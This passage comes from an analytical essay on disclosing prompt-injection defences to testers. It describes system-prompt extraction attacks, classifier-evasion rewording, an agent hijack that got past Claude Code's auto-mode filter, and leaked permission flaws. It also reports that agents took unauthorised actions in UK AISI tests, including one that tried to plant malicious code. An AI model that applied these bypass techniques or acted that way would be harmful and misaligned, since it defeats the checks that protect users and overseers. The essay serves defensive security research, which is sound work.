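| Trajectory Labs, 72 scenarios | 0 of 720 | 0 to 0.4%, or up to 4% if repeated runs add nothing |
| Rehberger, two of his variants | 3 of 5 each | 15% to 95% each |
| Rehberger, another variant | 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% |
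| veganmosfet | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

Rehberger's samples are small, but they show that his attack is more effective than those in the evaluation. If its success rate were 0.4%, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would be less than one in a million.

The high percentages are biased too, because researchers usually develop an attack until it works and then measure how reliably it works, so failed ideas are seldom counted. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Rehberger considers his results representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive. Even veganmosfet called the combination of Opus 5 and auto mode the hardest prompt injection challenge so far.

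It is also debatable whether Rehberger's attack was prompt injection. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, at first treated it that way, then agreed with a reader that Claude had never followed malicious instructions from the website. Claude had acted sensibly in an environment that the attacker had set up so that sensible actions were dangerous. The distinction would matter little to the computer's owner, but an evaluator who defined prompt injection strictly could leave this whole kind of attack out of the test scenarios.

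Neither researcher needed Anthropic's permission to study the defence. Anyone with Claude Code can run it repeatedly on their own machine and watch what the agent does. By recording the traffic between the program and Anthropic's servers, veganmosfet also captured the filter's verdicts. The filter blocks actions that score above 50 for severity, and the recorded scores were 78 in a run it stopped and 15 in one it allowed. CAISI and UK AISI had received the scores of Anthropic's earlier classifiers as privileged information, but a determined user could obtain something similar for auto mode without asking.

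It is hard to tell how much the published design helped attackers. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* cites Anthropic's article to explain auto mode, and demonstrates another attack that ran code on the computer of a user who had asked for a security review. The attack worked with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. It also worked unchanged on OpenAI's Codex, so knowing about Anthropic's filter can't have been essential, at least there.

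### Anthropic's reply to Rehberger

Rehberger reported his attack to Anthropic, which told him that auto mode was working as designed. By his paraphrase, quoted by The Next Web, Anthropic considers auto mode a convenience with a best-effort filter, not a security guarantee. Crosley adds that Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", a label for reports that require no fix.

The reply is consistent with the August announcement, in which Anthropic warned that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommended that people review important changes themselves. Anthropic wanted auto mode to catch more dangerous commands than an ordinary user would, not to stop every attacker. In its study of 1,053 paid testers, people caught a dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. By that standard, a filter can be well worth having even if a determined attacker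 can get past it.

Still, a reader who saw "none of the 720 attack attempts succeeded" could easily have expected more than a best-effort defence. In a few of Rehberger's test runs, according to Willison, auto mode's filter also blocked Claude when it noticed the malicious program and tried to shut it down.

If Anthropic doesn't treat the filter as a security boundary, it may not fix the bypasses that testers find. Their results are more useful to customers, who can decide what other protections to put around the agent. Rehberger advises running the agent in an isolated environment, restricting its network connections and keeping passwords and keys out of its reach. These architectural defences would limit the damage from his attack whether or not the filter detected it.

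### When a company withholds access

The voluntary agreements gave the government testers deep access, but only as long as the companies chose to provide it. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, the Financial Times reported (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Only selected American organisations could use the model at the time, but UK AISI had been able to test its predecessor, Mythos 5, which was restricted in the same way.

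A few weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported that agents took 19 unauthorised actions during its cybersecurity tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, but a human rejected the code. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and disabled the developers' cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic then paused some outside cybersecurity evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. Neither side has publicly connected those events with the decision on Mythos 5.1.

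The British government said that UK AISI was still working closely with Anthropic, and UK AISI may yet receive the model. But Ticong notes that it is too late for UK AISI's findings to change the safeguards before launch. Most of what UK AISI found in Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters in 2025 came from repeated rounds of attack and repair, many of them before launch.

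## What do attackers gain if the details escape?

Companies that limit what testers may learn usually worry that the details will reach criminals. A leak does harm only to the extent that it lets attackers do more than they already could. The harm is small if attackers could have found out the same things themselves, or if knowing them hardly helps.

Suppose an attacker has a probability *q* of working out the details without a leak. The attacker succeeds at a rate of *s*₁ with the details and *s*₀ without them. Before a leak, the average success rate is *q* × *s*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *s*₀. Afterwards, it is *s*₁. The leak therefore adds:

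(1 − *q*) × (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

In Nasr and colleagues' test, attacks on the MELON defense succeeded 19 percentage points more often when the attacker knew how it worked. A leak would therefore raise the success rate by 19 points if attackers had no other way to learn how MELON works. If they had a 60% chance of working it out without the leak, it would raise the rate by 7.6 points on average (0.4 × 19).

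### How hard is it to extract a system prompt?

People have been extracting system prompts from chatbots for years. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) cite Microsoft's Bing Chat and Snapchat's My AI, both of which leaked their full prompts in 2023, and measure how long different protections last.

The researchers put three invented credentials in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, switched off the model's built-in safety filters, and used the same model to write attacks. The attacking program made ten attempts per round, kept the five that had revealed the most, and based new attempts on them. The table shows how many attempts the program needed to extract nearly everything.

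| Protection | Attempts before a near-complete leak |
|---|---|
| None | About 90 |
| Filters on the user's messages | About 390 |
| Rules in the prompt against revealing credentials | About 490 |
| Tags that mark the user's text as data | About 840 |
| A statement that the prompt outranks the user | About 2,470 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | About 2,770 |
| All of the above protections combined | No credential leaked in 5,000 |
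| A filter on the model's replies, alone or with the rest | Nothing leaked in 15,000 |

Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence that relied on the model eventually broke. But the combination in the second-to-last row leaked something in only 23 of 5,000 attempts, and the worst of those leaks revealed no more than the assistant's name or a couple of phrases.

A criminal would probably need more attempts than the program did. The program chose its best attempts using a score that compared each reply with the real prompt and credentials. A criminal couldn't calculate that score, and might not know whether a model had revealed its prompt or invented one.

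The reply filter's perfect record is less impressive than it looks. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing part of the system prompt word for word. The researchers also looked for exact text when counting leaks, and they acknowledge that both checks would miss a paraphrase or an encoded reply. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

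A filter that looks for exact matches protects passwords better than it protects rules. If the email assistant's reply paraphrased the rule that it may write to anyone already in a thread, the filter would let the reply through, and the attacker would learn everything useful about the rule.

The program could also send messages directly to the model, whereas an outsider who wants the email assistant's prompt has to send an email that makes the assistant mail the prompt back. Anyone who can do that has already carried out a successful prompt injection, and might gain more by using it to get the price list. Hundreds of attempts by email would also be easier to notice than hundreds of messages to a public chatbot. An employee who uses the assistant every day could extract the prompt much more easily, so the main risk to its secrecy comes from inside the company.

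Some companies publish part of the text. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, reported that Anthropic had started publishing the system prompts of its chat products and had promised to keep them up to date. For current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* contains one version of the core prompt, which Claude uses in some chats with web search turned off. Someone planning an indirect injection would be more interested in the instructions for chats with web search turned on, because those chats expose the model to strangers' text. Still, Anthropic evidently doesn't depend on hiding the part it publishes, which fits OWASP's advice not to treat a system prompt as a secret.

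### Practising on a different filter

A model can repeat its system prompt, but a classifier returns only a verdict or a score, so attackers can't get its threshold or weights by asking. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* that attackers who see only verdicts have to work by trial and error, which takes longer and makes success less certain.

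An attacker who doesn't know a filter's details can partly make up for this by practising on another filter. Hackett and colleagues attacked Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, a closed filter that gives only a verdict. They used eight automated methods to reword 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks, at first using only Prompt Shield's verdicts. They then repeated the test with guidance from Protect AI's open filter, which also gives scores.

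| Changes to the text | Injections that Prompt Shield missed | Jailbreaks that Prompt Shield missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 10% |
| Rewording guided by Prompt Shield's verdicts | 64% | 13% |
| Rewording guided by the open filter as well | 70% | 15% |
| Generic changes that ignore how the filter works | 72% | 60% |

(The last three rows are averages across several methods.)

The open filter helped only a little. The average gain was about six points for injections and roughly one more text out of 78 for jailbreaks. The largest single gain was about ten points, and one of the eight methods did slightly worse when it used the open filter. Generic changes, which require no knowledge of any filter, did at least as well on injections and far better on jailbreaks.

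Anyone can download the open filter, so attackers can gain even these six points without a leak. A leak of the closed filter itself would presumably help them more, since they could practise on it directly. But even with full access to the scores of Meta's Prompt Guard, the same eight methods got fewer than 3% of their injections past it on average. With the same access, they got 95% past an older Protect AI filter. In this test, the choice of filter mattered much more than whether the attacker could see its scores.

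All these figures count texts that a filter missed, and some of those texts might not have worked on the model. Prompt Shield was also the only closed filter in the study.

Attackers can also learn from how a system responds. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found in *STACK* that attackers can exploit knowing which component blocked a request. That is one more reason for the email assistant to discard blocked mail silently, whatever the company tells its testers.

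### The Claude Code leak

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. A new release contained a debugging file from which anyone could reconstruct about 512,000 lines, including the prompts and the code that determines which commands need permission. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging and said no customer data or credentials had leaked (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). The model's weights stayed secret. Copies of the code spread within hours, and Anthropic could not remove them all with copyright notices.

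The leak is a natural experiment because it made the details of a widely used agent's defences public overnight. Its effect depends on what outsiders could see before. Claude Code runs on its users' computers, so they already had a compressed copy of the program. VentureBeat points out that they could extract all the text in it even before the leak, and that the readable source mainly saved them research. *A Look Inside Claude's Leaked AI Coding Agent* (2026), from the security company Varonis, warns of serious consequences but also notes that Anthropic's public documentation already covered most of the safety features.

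| Part of Claude Code | What outsiders had before | What the leak added |
|---|---|---|
| Safety features and permission modes | Public documentation of most of them | How each one works in detail |
| Prompts | Text they could extract from the program | The surrounding code, in readable form |
| Permission checks | Compressed code that was hard to read | Readable code with the programmers' comments |
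| Model weights | Nothing | Nothing |

Even the source code was not entirely new to outsiders, because Anthropic had exposed an early version in a similar way in February 2025. In November that year, SpecterOps' *An Evening with Claude (Code)* (2025) started from a blog post about a debugging file from an early release, found that the program had changed a great deal since, and turned to other people's reports of past flaws.

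### Flaws that researchers found in the leaked code

Two security companies soon reported four flaws between them.

| Flaw | Reported by | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code could skip a user's list of forbidden commands | Adversa AI | May have fixed it on April 1, and fixed other permission flaws on April 8 and 9 |
| Looking up a program could run an attacker's command | Phoenix Security | Closed the report as "Informative", then fixed what appears to be the same code on April 10 |
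| Opening a file in an editor could run an attacker's command | Phoenix Security | Strengthened this step on April 15 |
| Fetching login credentials could run an attacker's command | Phoenix Security | Replied that the program was working as designed |

The first flaw is the most relevant to prompt injection. A user can give Claude Code a list of commands it must not run. Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026) describes how a malicious project could get the agent to issue a command that the program would not check against that list. The program would instead ask the user for approval, without warning that the command was on the list. The leaked code included a comment explaining why the programmers had limited the check, and a newer version of the check that didn't have the flaw but was not active in public releases. An outsider with only the compressed program would have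 struggled to find either. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) adds that the model refused some of the more obviously malicious test commands, so an attacker would have had to get past the model too.

The exact date of the repair is unclear. On April 4, Adversa AI wrote that the version released on April 1 had "seemingly fixed" the problem. But Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists that change under PowerShell, a command tool used mainly on Windows, whereas Adversa AI had found the flaw in the code for Bash, a different command tool. Several fixes to Bash permissions followed about a week later. The changelog doesn't link any of these fixes to the leak. If they correspond to the reported flaws, Anthropic had fixed three of the four within 15 days.

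Phoenix Security's *Claude Code Critical vulnerability* (2026) shows how quickly researchers can work from source code. The company began its analysis on the day of the leak. It used AI models to narrow about 100 possible flaws to eight, then confirmed three. It reported the credentials flaw to Anthropic that evening and had a reply within eight hours.

Phoenix and Anthropic disagree about whether these are security flaws. To exploit the one in the program lookup, an attacker must first control a setting on the victim's computer. Anthropic argued that anyone who can do that can probably run code there already, and so gains nothing. Phoenix replied that an ordinary project file can change such a setting without running any code. Anthropic later fixed the problem, which suggests that it saw some value in doing so. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists the credentials flaw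 in *CVE-2026-35022 Detail*, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and the label "Disputed".

Researchers had been finding similar flaws before the leak. OSV's *GHSA-qgqw-h4xq-7w8w* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, records a way around Claude Code's approval prompt that became public on February 3. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes two more vulnerabilities, which the security company Check Point disclosed the same month and Anthropic patched. Four flaws within days is a faster rate than three in a month, but the leak was also front-page technology news, so many more people than usual were examining Claude Code that week. Security companies also had a commercial reason to publish what they found.

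All four flaws that followed the leak were in ordinary code, which Anthropic could repair. The leak is much weaker evidence of what happens when criminals get the wording of prompts, because anyone could already get Claude Code's prompts before it.

Anthropic also benefited from the reports, but it could have gotten the same benefit without the leak by privately showing the source code to Adversa AI and Phoenix.

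### Did criminals use the leaked code?

Security companies issued many warnings. Varonis wrote that attackers could now design malicious projects to exploit unknown flaws. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium was more cautious, telling SecurityWeek that the code was "not a foolproof roadmap to exploitation" but gave meaningful insight into how Claude Code enforces permissions and resists abuse.

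The documented attacks mostly used news of the leak rather than its contents. Within 24 hours, criminals were offering fake copies of the leaked code that installed password-stealing software, according to Trend Micro (2026). The same group had been running this kind of operation since February, impersonating more than 25 software brands, so it would probably have used other bait without Anthropic's leak. Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026) describes a similar trap that researchers at the security company Zscaler found on the code-sharing site GitHub.

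The Hacker News (2026) reports the closest thing to an attack based on leaked details. The leaked source code for Claude Code mentioned software packages that Anthropic used internally. Someone published packages under those names or similar ones, apparently so that people who tried to build Claude Code from the leaked source would download them by mistake. Ordinary users of Claude Code were not the likely victims.

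A more serious attack happened on the same day. It was unrelated to the leak, although some news reports covered the two together. Criminals put malicious versions of axios, a popular software component, on the site from which many people install Claude Code. Anyone who installed or updated Claude Code from there during a period of about three hours may have received the malware.

No criminal is publicly known to have used any of the four reported flaws against a real user. On April 1, SOCRadar's *Claude Code Leak* (2026) found no public evidence of stolen user data, but one day was far too short to tell. Victims might also never learn how the attacker got in. The lack of known cases therefore suggests that there have been no large-scale attacks, which somebody would probably have noticed, but it doesn't rule out a few careful ones.

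The company with the email assistant should be cautious about taking comfort from this. Its code runs on its own servers, so outsiders have no compressed copy to study, and they have no equivalent of Anthropic's public documentation. In the formula's terms, *q* was high for Claude Code before the leak and would be much lower for the assistant, so a similar leak could help attackers more. But far fewer people would want to attack one company's assistant than a product used all over the world.

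### How often do details escape through testers?

Anthropic leaked Claude Code's source through its own release process, with no tester involved. Nolan reports that it had left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public days earlier. So a company that tells testers nothing can still lose its secrets, but each tester it briefs is another person who might leak them or have them stolen.

In 2022, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, found that one of its employees had been reading researchers' reports and submitting the same flaws to customers under another name to collect rewards. The damage was limited because the flaws went to companies that could fix them, but someone with the same access could have sold them to criminals.

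Outsiders have also stolen security reports and testing tools. In 2015, Mozilla disclosed that an intruder had used a privileged account to read confidential reports in its bug database. Mozilla believed the intruder had used one of the flaws to attack users of its Firefox browser. In 2020, the security company FireEye announced that government-backed hackers had stolen the tools its testers used to attack customers' systems. At the time, it had seen no evidence that anyone had used the stolen tools.

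None of these cases involved defences against prompt injection. They are also few compared with the many thousands of reports and tests that companies commission, which suggests that serious leaks through testers are uncommon. The true number of leaks is certainly higher than the known number, because a client may never find out that someone has copied a contractor's files, and the contractor has good reasons to keep quiet.

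In all three cases, the valuable material was flaws or the means to exploit them, not descriptions of defences. The same is probably true of the email assistant. Suppose 5% of a criminal's emails would work without inside information, 8% would work if the criminal had read the system prompt, and 60% would work if they copied the tester's best email. A leaked prompt would then raise the criminal's success rate by at most three percentage points, while a leaked test report would raise it by 55 until the company found a way to block the attack.

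Keeping the prompt from the tester would not remove that larger risk. A tester who stole the price list without knowing anything about the defences would still write down how to do it, and that report would be just as dangerous if an attacker got it.

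## Does an informed test still represent real attackers?

When a company gives a tester its prompts, rules and code, the email assistant is being tested against someone who knows far more than most of the people likely to attack it.

An informed tester may find flaws that no outsider would reach. If a bug matters only to someone who knows the name of an internal mailing list, the company might spend a week fixing it while a simpler weakness stays open. OpenAI raised the same concern, noting that real attackers would lack the access it had given UK AISI.

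Documents also affect what the tester tries. If they describe the filter on incoming mail in detail, the tester may spend most of the ten days on it and never try a calendar invitation, which the assistant also reads but nobody documented. A tester without documents has no reason to favour the filter.

The hardest objection to answer is that an informed tester may succeed too quickly to show whether security staff would notice a real attacker's repeated attempts. In the 2025 email contest, successful teams needed an average of 506 submissions to beat one of the filters. An attacker who sent that many malicious emails to one company would give its security staff hundreds of chances to notice. An informed tester who succeeds on the third email gives them only two chances before the attack works.

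SentinelOne's *Breaking the Black Box* calls black-box assessment the "most authentic test" of an AI system's security. In this case study, testers attacked a government office's chatbot that answers residents' questions about education. They did not know its system prompt or architecture. The chatbot refused direct commands, role play and requests presented as teaching material. Requests disguised as routine software testing worked better, and the testers eventually obtained a nearly word-for-word copy of the system prompt.

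The case supports both sides. The testers found a real weakness using a method open to any member of the public. But they got the prompt anyway, so secrecy would not have kept it from an equally skilled attacker. SentinelOne, which sells AI security products, doesn't report how many attempts this took, so it is hard to judge whether monitoring would have stopped a real attacker first.

### What attackers can learn without a briefing

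Supporters of disclosure reply that real attackers can also learn how a system is defended. They can probe it for months, and automated search lets them make many attempts with little effort. One such program, *PISmith* (2026), reached a success rate of 95% against a small OpenAI model that had resisted every fixed attack. Employees may already know the details of a defence, and it can stay in use long after those details leak.

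*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers use "adaptive" for two different abilities, knowing how a defence works and refining an attack by repeatedly querying the target. Some replies to the realism objection depend on the second ability, so they fail if the company can ban the attacker early.

| How an attacker becomes informed | Does it require repeated queries without a ban? | In the case of the email assistant |
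|---|---|---|
| Probing for months | Yes | New sender addresses are easy to get, but the sender may see no results |
| Automated search | Yes, unless the attacker can practise on a good copy | Anyone can rent the same model, but not the company's prompt and settings |
| Working for the company | No | Employees can use the assistant every day and may know its rules |
| Obtaining leaked details | No | The prompt may stay in use for years after a copy escapes |

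The first two replies are strong for a public chatbot that anyone can use under a new name, and weaker for a service that checks its customers' identities. The email assistant falls in between. The other two replies hold even if bans work perfectly, but apply to fewer attackers.

### Contests with hidden defences

Two public contests show what people can achieve when they don't know the defences but can keep trying. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) describes an online game in which each player wrote a prompt to make a model grant access only to someone with a secret code. Other players tried to get in. They could see the model's replies but not the prompt, and they didn't know in advance which of three models they were attacking. Players made 563,349 attacks on 118,377 defences.

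Many defence prompts contained the access code, which encouraged attackers to make the model reveal its prompt first and then enter the code. The attackers started out uninformed, but they soon learned how the model was defended.

The other contest took place at SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes how teams tried to extract a secret from models that other teams had defended. Everyone knew from the rules that a defence consisted of a system prompt and up to two filters on the model's replies, one in ordinary code and one using a language model, but attackers didn't see the contents of any of these. Before making scored attempts, they could practise on every defence, limited only by the server's rate limits.

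Only 4% of the 137,063 chats extracted a secret, and 30 of the 65 attacking teams never extracted one, but each of the 44 defences failed at least once. The most successful attackers worked out exactly how the defences operated. For example, some defences contained decoy secrets, which attackers identified because the same wrong answer kept coming back.

The results resemble those of the 2025 human contest, in which a large crowd without inside information also beat every challenge. Although most individuals fail against a hidden defence, a crowd succeeds. For a company that only wants to know whether its defence can fail, a crowd may therefore be a good substitute for telling testers how the defence works.

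However, the attackers in both of these contests saw the model's reply to every attempt, which the sender of an email usually would not. The SaTML attackers also had some relevant knowledge, since many correctly assumed that other teams would build defences like their own. Two of the three teams that won prizes for attacking had also won prizes for defending. Building a similar defence probably helped them, though they may simply have been better than the other teams.

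Crowds of testers are also becoming harder to recruit. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes an indirect prompt injection competition that opened in October with $300,000 in prizes. The top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a Melbourne lawyer who happened to be good at tricking models. Attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it.

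### Telling testers about decoys

The realism objection depends on knowledge changing how testers behave. A large experiment on conventional networks measured this directly. *The Tularosa Study* (2019) describes the design, and *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses how far the testers got.

The 139 participants were professional penetration testers. Each spent a day alone attacking a copy of the same simulated network, which had 50 real computers. About half of the testers also faced 50 decoys, which looked like real computers in a scan but could not be broken into. Separately, the researchers told about half of the testers that there might be deception on the network. They assigned people at random to the four resulting groups. They excluded 16 people from the analysis, mostly because of a late start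 or problems with data collection.

| Group | Testers | Detected attacks on real machines using one well-known flaw | Successful attacks the tester reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 3.87 | 8.4 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 3.82 | 4.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.90 | 2.3 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 0.87 | 1.9 |

(The last two columns are averages per tester.)

The decoys slowed testers down. Warning testers about the decoys didn't help them avoid them, and may have made things worse. Warned testers aimed an attack tool at twice as many decoys as unwarned testers (3.4 against 1.7 on average), and set off their first decoy alarm after about 12 minutes instead of 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned testers were hunting for the deception, and one tester admitted wasting a lot of time that way. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys,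 and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes.

Some testers who received the warning but faced no decoys blamed their failures on deception that didn't exist, and one reported that the network "was filled with deception". But the warning had no statistically significant effect where there were no decoys. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues left out non-significant comparisons for lack of space, so the published results may look more consistent than the full set.

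Secrecy caused a different problem, because testers who faced decoys without a warning were as likely to call the network secure as insecure. A client who had hidden the decoys would have received reassuring reports from people who had put much of their effort into attacking fake machines.

These findings apply only partly to the email assistant. The warning in the experiment was one vague sentence, but a tester who reads the assistant's rules learns much more. The equivalent would have been giving testers a list of the fake machines so they could ignore them. In an earlier pilot study, the researchers told people specifically to expect decoys, and they started more slowly instead of rushing in. The main test also lasted only a day, while more than half of the participants said their usual engagements took a week or longer.

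The experiment therefore suggests that informed testers behave differently from uninformed ones, but it doesn't show that a full explanation makes them less effective. It is stronger evidence against briefings that only hint at a defence. A company that tells its tester only "we have some AI protections" may change how the tester behaves without providing the information needed to test those protections well.

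Decoys can also mislead AI attackers. Townsend (2026), in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets*, reports tests in which deceptive text lured attacking agents into dead ends, cutting their success by up to 91% and raising the cost of a successful attack 23-fold. Those figures measure the effect of the decoys, not the effect of warning attackers about them. An AI attacker warned about decoys might waste more time than an unwarned one, as people did, or less.

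### Prompt injection in the wild

If most real attackers are unskilled, an informed professional is a poor model of them. Researchers have begun collecting prompt injections from the public web, and most are crude.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, mainly from October 2025, and added results from two search engines for internet-connected devices. It confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. Many came from website owners who wanted to keep AI systems from using their content or to detect automated visitors, not from criminals.

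Khodayari and colleagues then tried the injections on 13 models in 5,200 trials. Smaller models that received a page as plain text followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time. When the page's structure was preserved, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Google reached a similar conclusion about attackers' skill from a scan it described in April 2026. The scan found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and a few attempts to steal data, which were less sophisticated than the promotional ones. Criminals had not yet made significant use of the data-theft techniques that researchers published in 2025. But malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and Google expected their number and sophistication to grow.

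Both searches started from well-known phrases, so they would easily have missed an injection that read like ordinary business correspondence. They also covered web pages, not private email. A skilled attacker who targeted one company's assistant would not appear in either collection.

Other reports from 2026 describe more ambitious attempts. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* lists 22 techniques its researchers saw in real attacks. One fraudulent advertisement for "military glasses" combined several of them to try to get an automated reviewer to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a real reviewing system. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) described websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments. By August, criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection, according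 to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

Legitimate companies have also injected prompts into AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had sent agents prompts asking for local data and operating instructions as a measure against abuse, and promised in December to stop. An agent that complied could have revealed part of its system prompt, so its operator's secrets might have reached an outsider even if no tester leaked them.

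OWASP again ranked prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models, although known harm remains limited (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). For now, the typical attacker is probably less capable than an uninformed professional tester, let alone an informed one. This supports the objection that informed tests are unrealistic, but a company that tests its assistant this year will probably still be using it when attackers have better tools.

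### Thousands of copies of the same attack

A test can produce many successful attacks and still cover only a narrow range of them. In November 2026, He and colleagues compared two attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, by having each attack the same small model on 560 practice tasks. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each program's successful attacks and tried three new kinds of attack on both copies.

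| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate during the practice tasks | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Tasks hijacked after training, under the strongest new attack | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The program that found more attacks produced the weaker defence. The researchers used only 40 tasks, so chance could explain some of the gap, and they had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked. But the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

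He and colleagues attribute the result partly to repetition. Once a program finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it with different wording. Both programs had measures to encourage variety, but these were based on the text, not the technique. RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. The researchers' system gives an extra reward for a successful attack that uses a new technique.

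Human attackers also repeat themselves, so withholding information from them doesn't guarantee variety. Players of Tensor Trust could see the attacks on their own accounts and copied the best ones, and Toyer and colleagues saw one strategy after another spread through the game over nine weeks. In the SaTML contest, the 5,461 successful chats had only 1,548 different opening messages.

Nobody seems to have measured whether disclosure widens or narrows the range of attacks that human testers try. It could do either, depending on what the company discloses. Sharing a filter's scores might narrow the range, as it seems to have done for Ma and colleagues' attack program. Sharing a list of everything the assistant reads and every action it can take should widen it, because each item gives testers another attack to try. If so, a company that shares only its filter's details runs the greatest risk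 of a narrow test.

The company can check for this afterwards by counting the distinct techniques, entry points and harmful actions in the tester's report. Forty successful emails that all exploit the model's trust in the accounts department count as roughly one finding.

### Two success rates for the email assistant

Suppose the company commissions two tests. In the uninformed test, 1% of the malicious emails succeed, and in the informed test, 20% do. The company wants to know how worried it should be.

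Its expected risk depends on who will attack it. If *N* malicious emails arrive in a year and a share *w* of them come from informed attackers, the expected number of successes is:

*N* × [(1 − *w*) × 0.01 + *w* × 0.20]

With 1,000 emails, 2% of them from informed attackers, the company should expect about 14 successes. Using only the uninformed test would have given a fairly close estimate of 10, while using only the informed test would have given 200. For this purpose, the realism objection is right. But the estimate is sensitive to *w*, the informed share, which the company can only guess. If a leak or a better attack tool raised that share to 10%, the expected number would roughly double to 29, even with the same total number of emails.

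The worst case depends on what a capable attacker could do, even if such attackers are rare. Willison takes this view in arguing that a filter that stops 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, because an attacker will look for the few that still work. If attempts are independent, an informed attacker who sends ten emails has an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰), compared with 10% for an uninformed one.

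Which figure matters more depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. If a leaked price list would cost the company a few thousand pounds, the company can reasonably plan around the expected number of leaks. If the assistant can make large payments, a single successful attack might ruin the company, so the informed test is the better guide.

An uninformed attacker can also make up for a low success rate by trying many times. At 1% per email, someone who sends 250 emails has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰). That chance would be lower if many of the emails failed for the same reason. Even so, the 1% is reassuring only if someone would notice and stop the attacker long before the 250th email. The company can find out whether that would happen only by letting a tester send the emails without warning its security staff.

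## What should be disclosed, to whom, and under what conditions?

The company with the email assistant can decide separately for each detail and each tester. Each time, it has to weigh the harm it would prevent by fixing extra flaws against the harm a leak might cause.

### A rule for each detail

Let *F* be the number of extra flaws that a tester would find because of the detail and that the company could fix. Let *H* be the average harm that each fix prevents. On the other side, *p* is the chance that the detail leaks through the tester, *D* is the extra harm per month after a leak, and *T* is the number of months until the company changes the defence. The company should disclose the detail if:

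*F* × *H* > *p* × *D* × *T*

*F* and *D* include only what disclosure changes. *F* excludes flaws the tester would have found anyway, and *D* excludes attacks by criminals who would have worked out the detail themselves.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a tester who can read the assistant's code finds two more fixable flaws than one who can't, each with a 10% chance of causing a £100,000 loss. Fixing them prevents £20,000 of expected losses. If the code leaked, attackers would do an extra £2,000 of damage a month for the three months before the company finished a new review, or £6,000 in all. With a 2% chance of a leak, the expected cost of sharing the code is £120, so the company should show it to the tester.

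The company will rarely know *p*, but it can calculate the value of *p* at which the two sides are equal, (*F* × *H*) / (*D* × *T*), and judge whether the real chance of a leak is likely to be lower.

| Detail | Harm prevented by extra fixes | Harm if the detail leaks | Break-even leak chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code and list of permissions | £20,000 | £2,000 × 3 months = £6,000 | Over 100% |
| Developer's tests of the model | £1,000 | £100 × 12 months = £1,200 | 83% |
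| Live filter scores | £1,500 | £500 × 6 months = £3,000 | 50% |
| System prompt | £3,000 | £1,000 × 12 months = £12,000 | 25% |
| A copy of the filter | £500 | £8,000 × 6 months = £48,000 | 1% |
| Staff passwords and access tokens | £0 | £50,000 × 0.1 months = £5,000 | 0% |

(All figures are invented. The row for a copy of the filter counts only what the tester would gain beyond live scores.)

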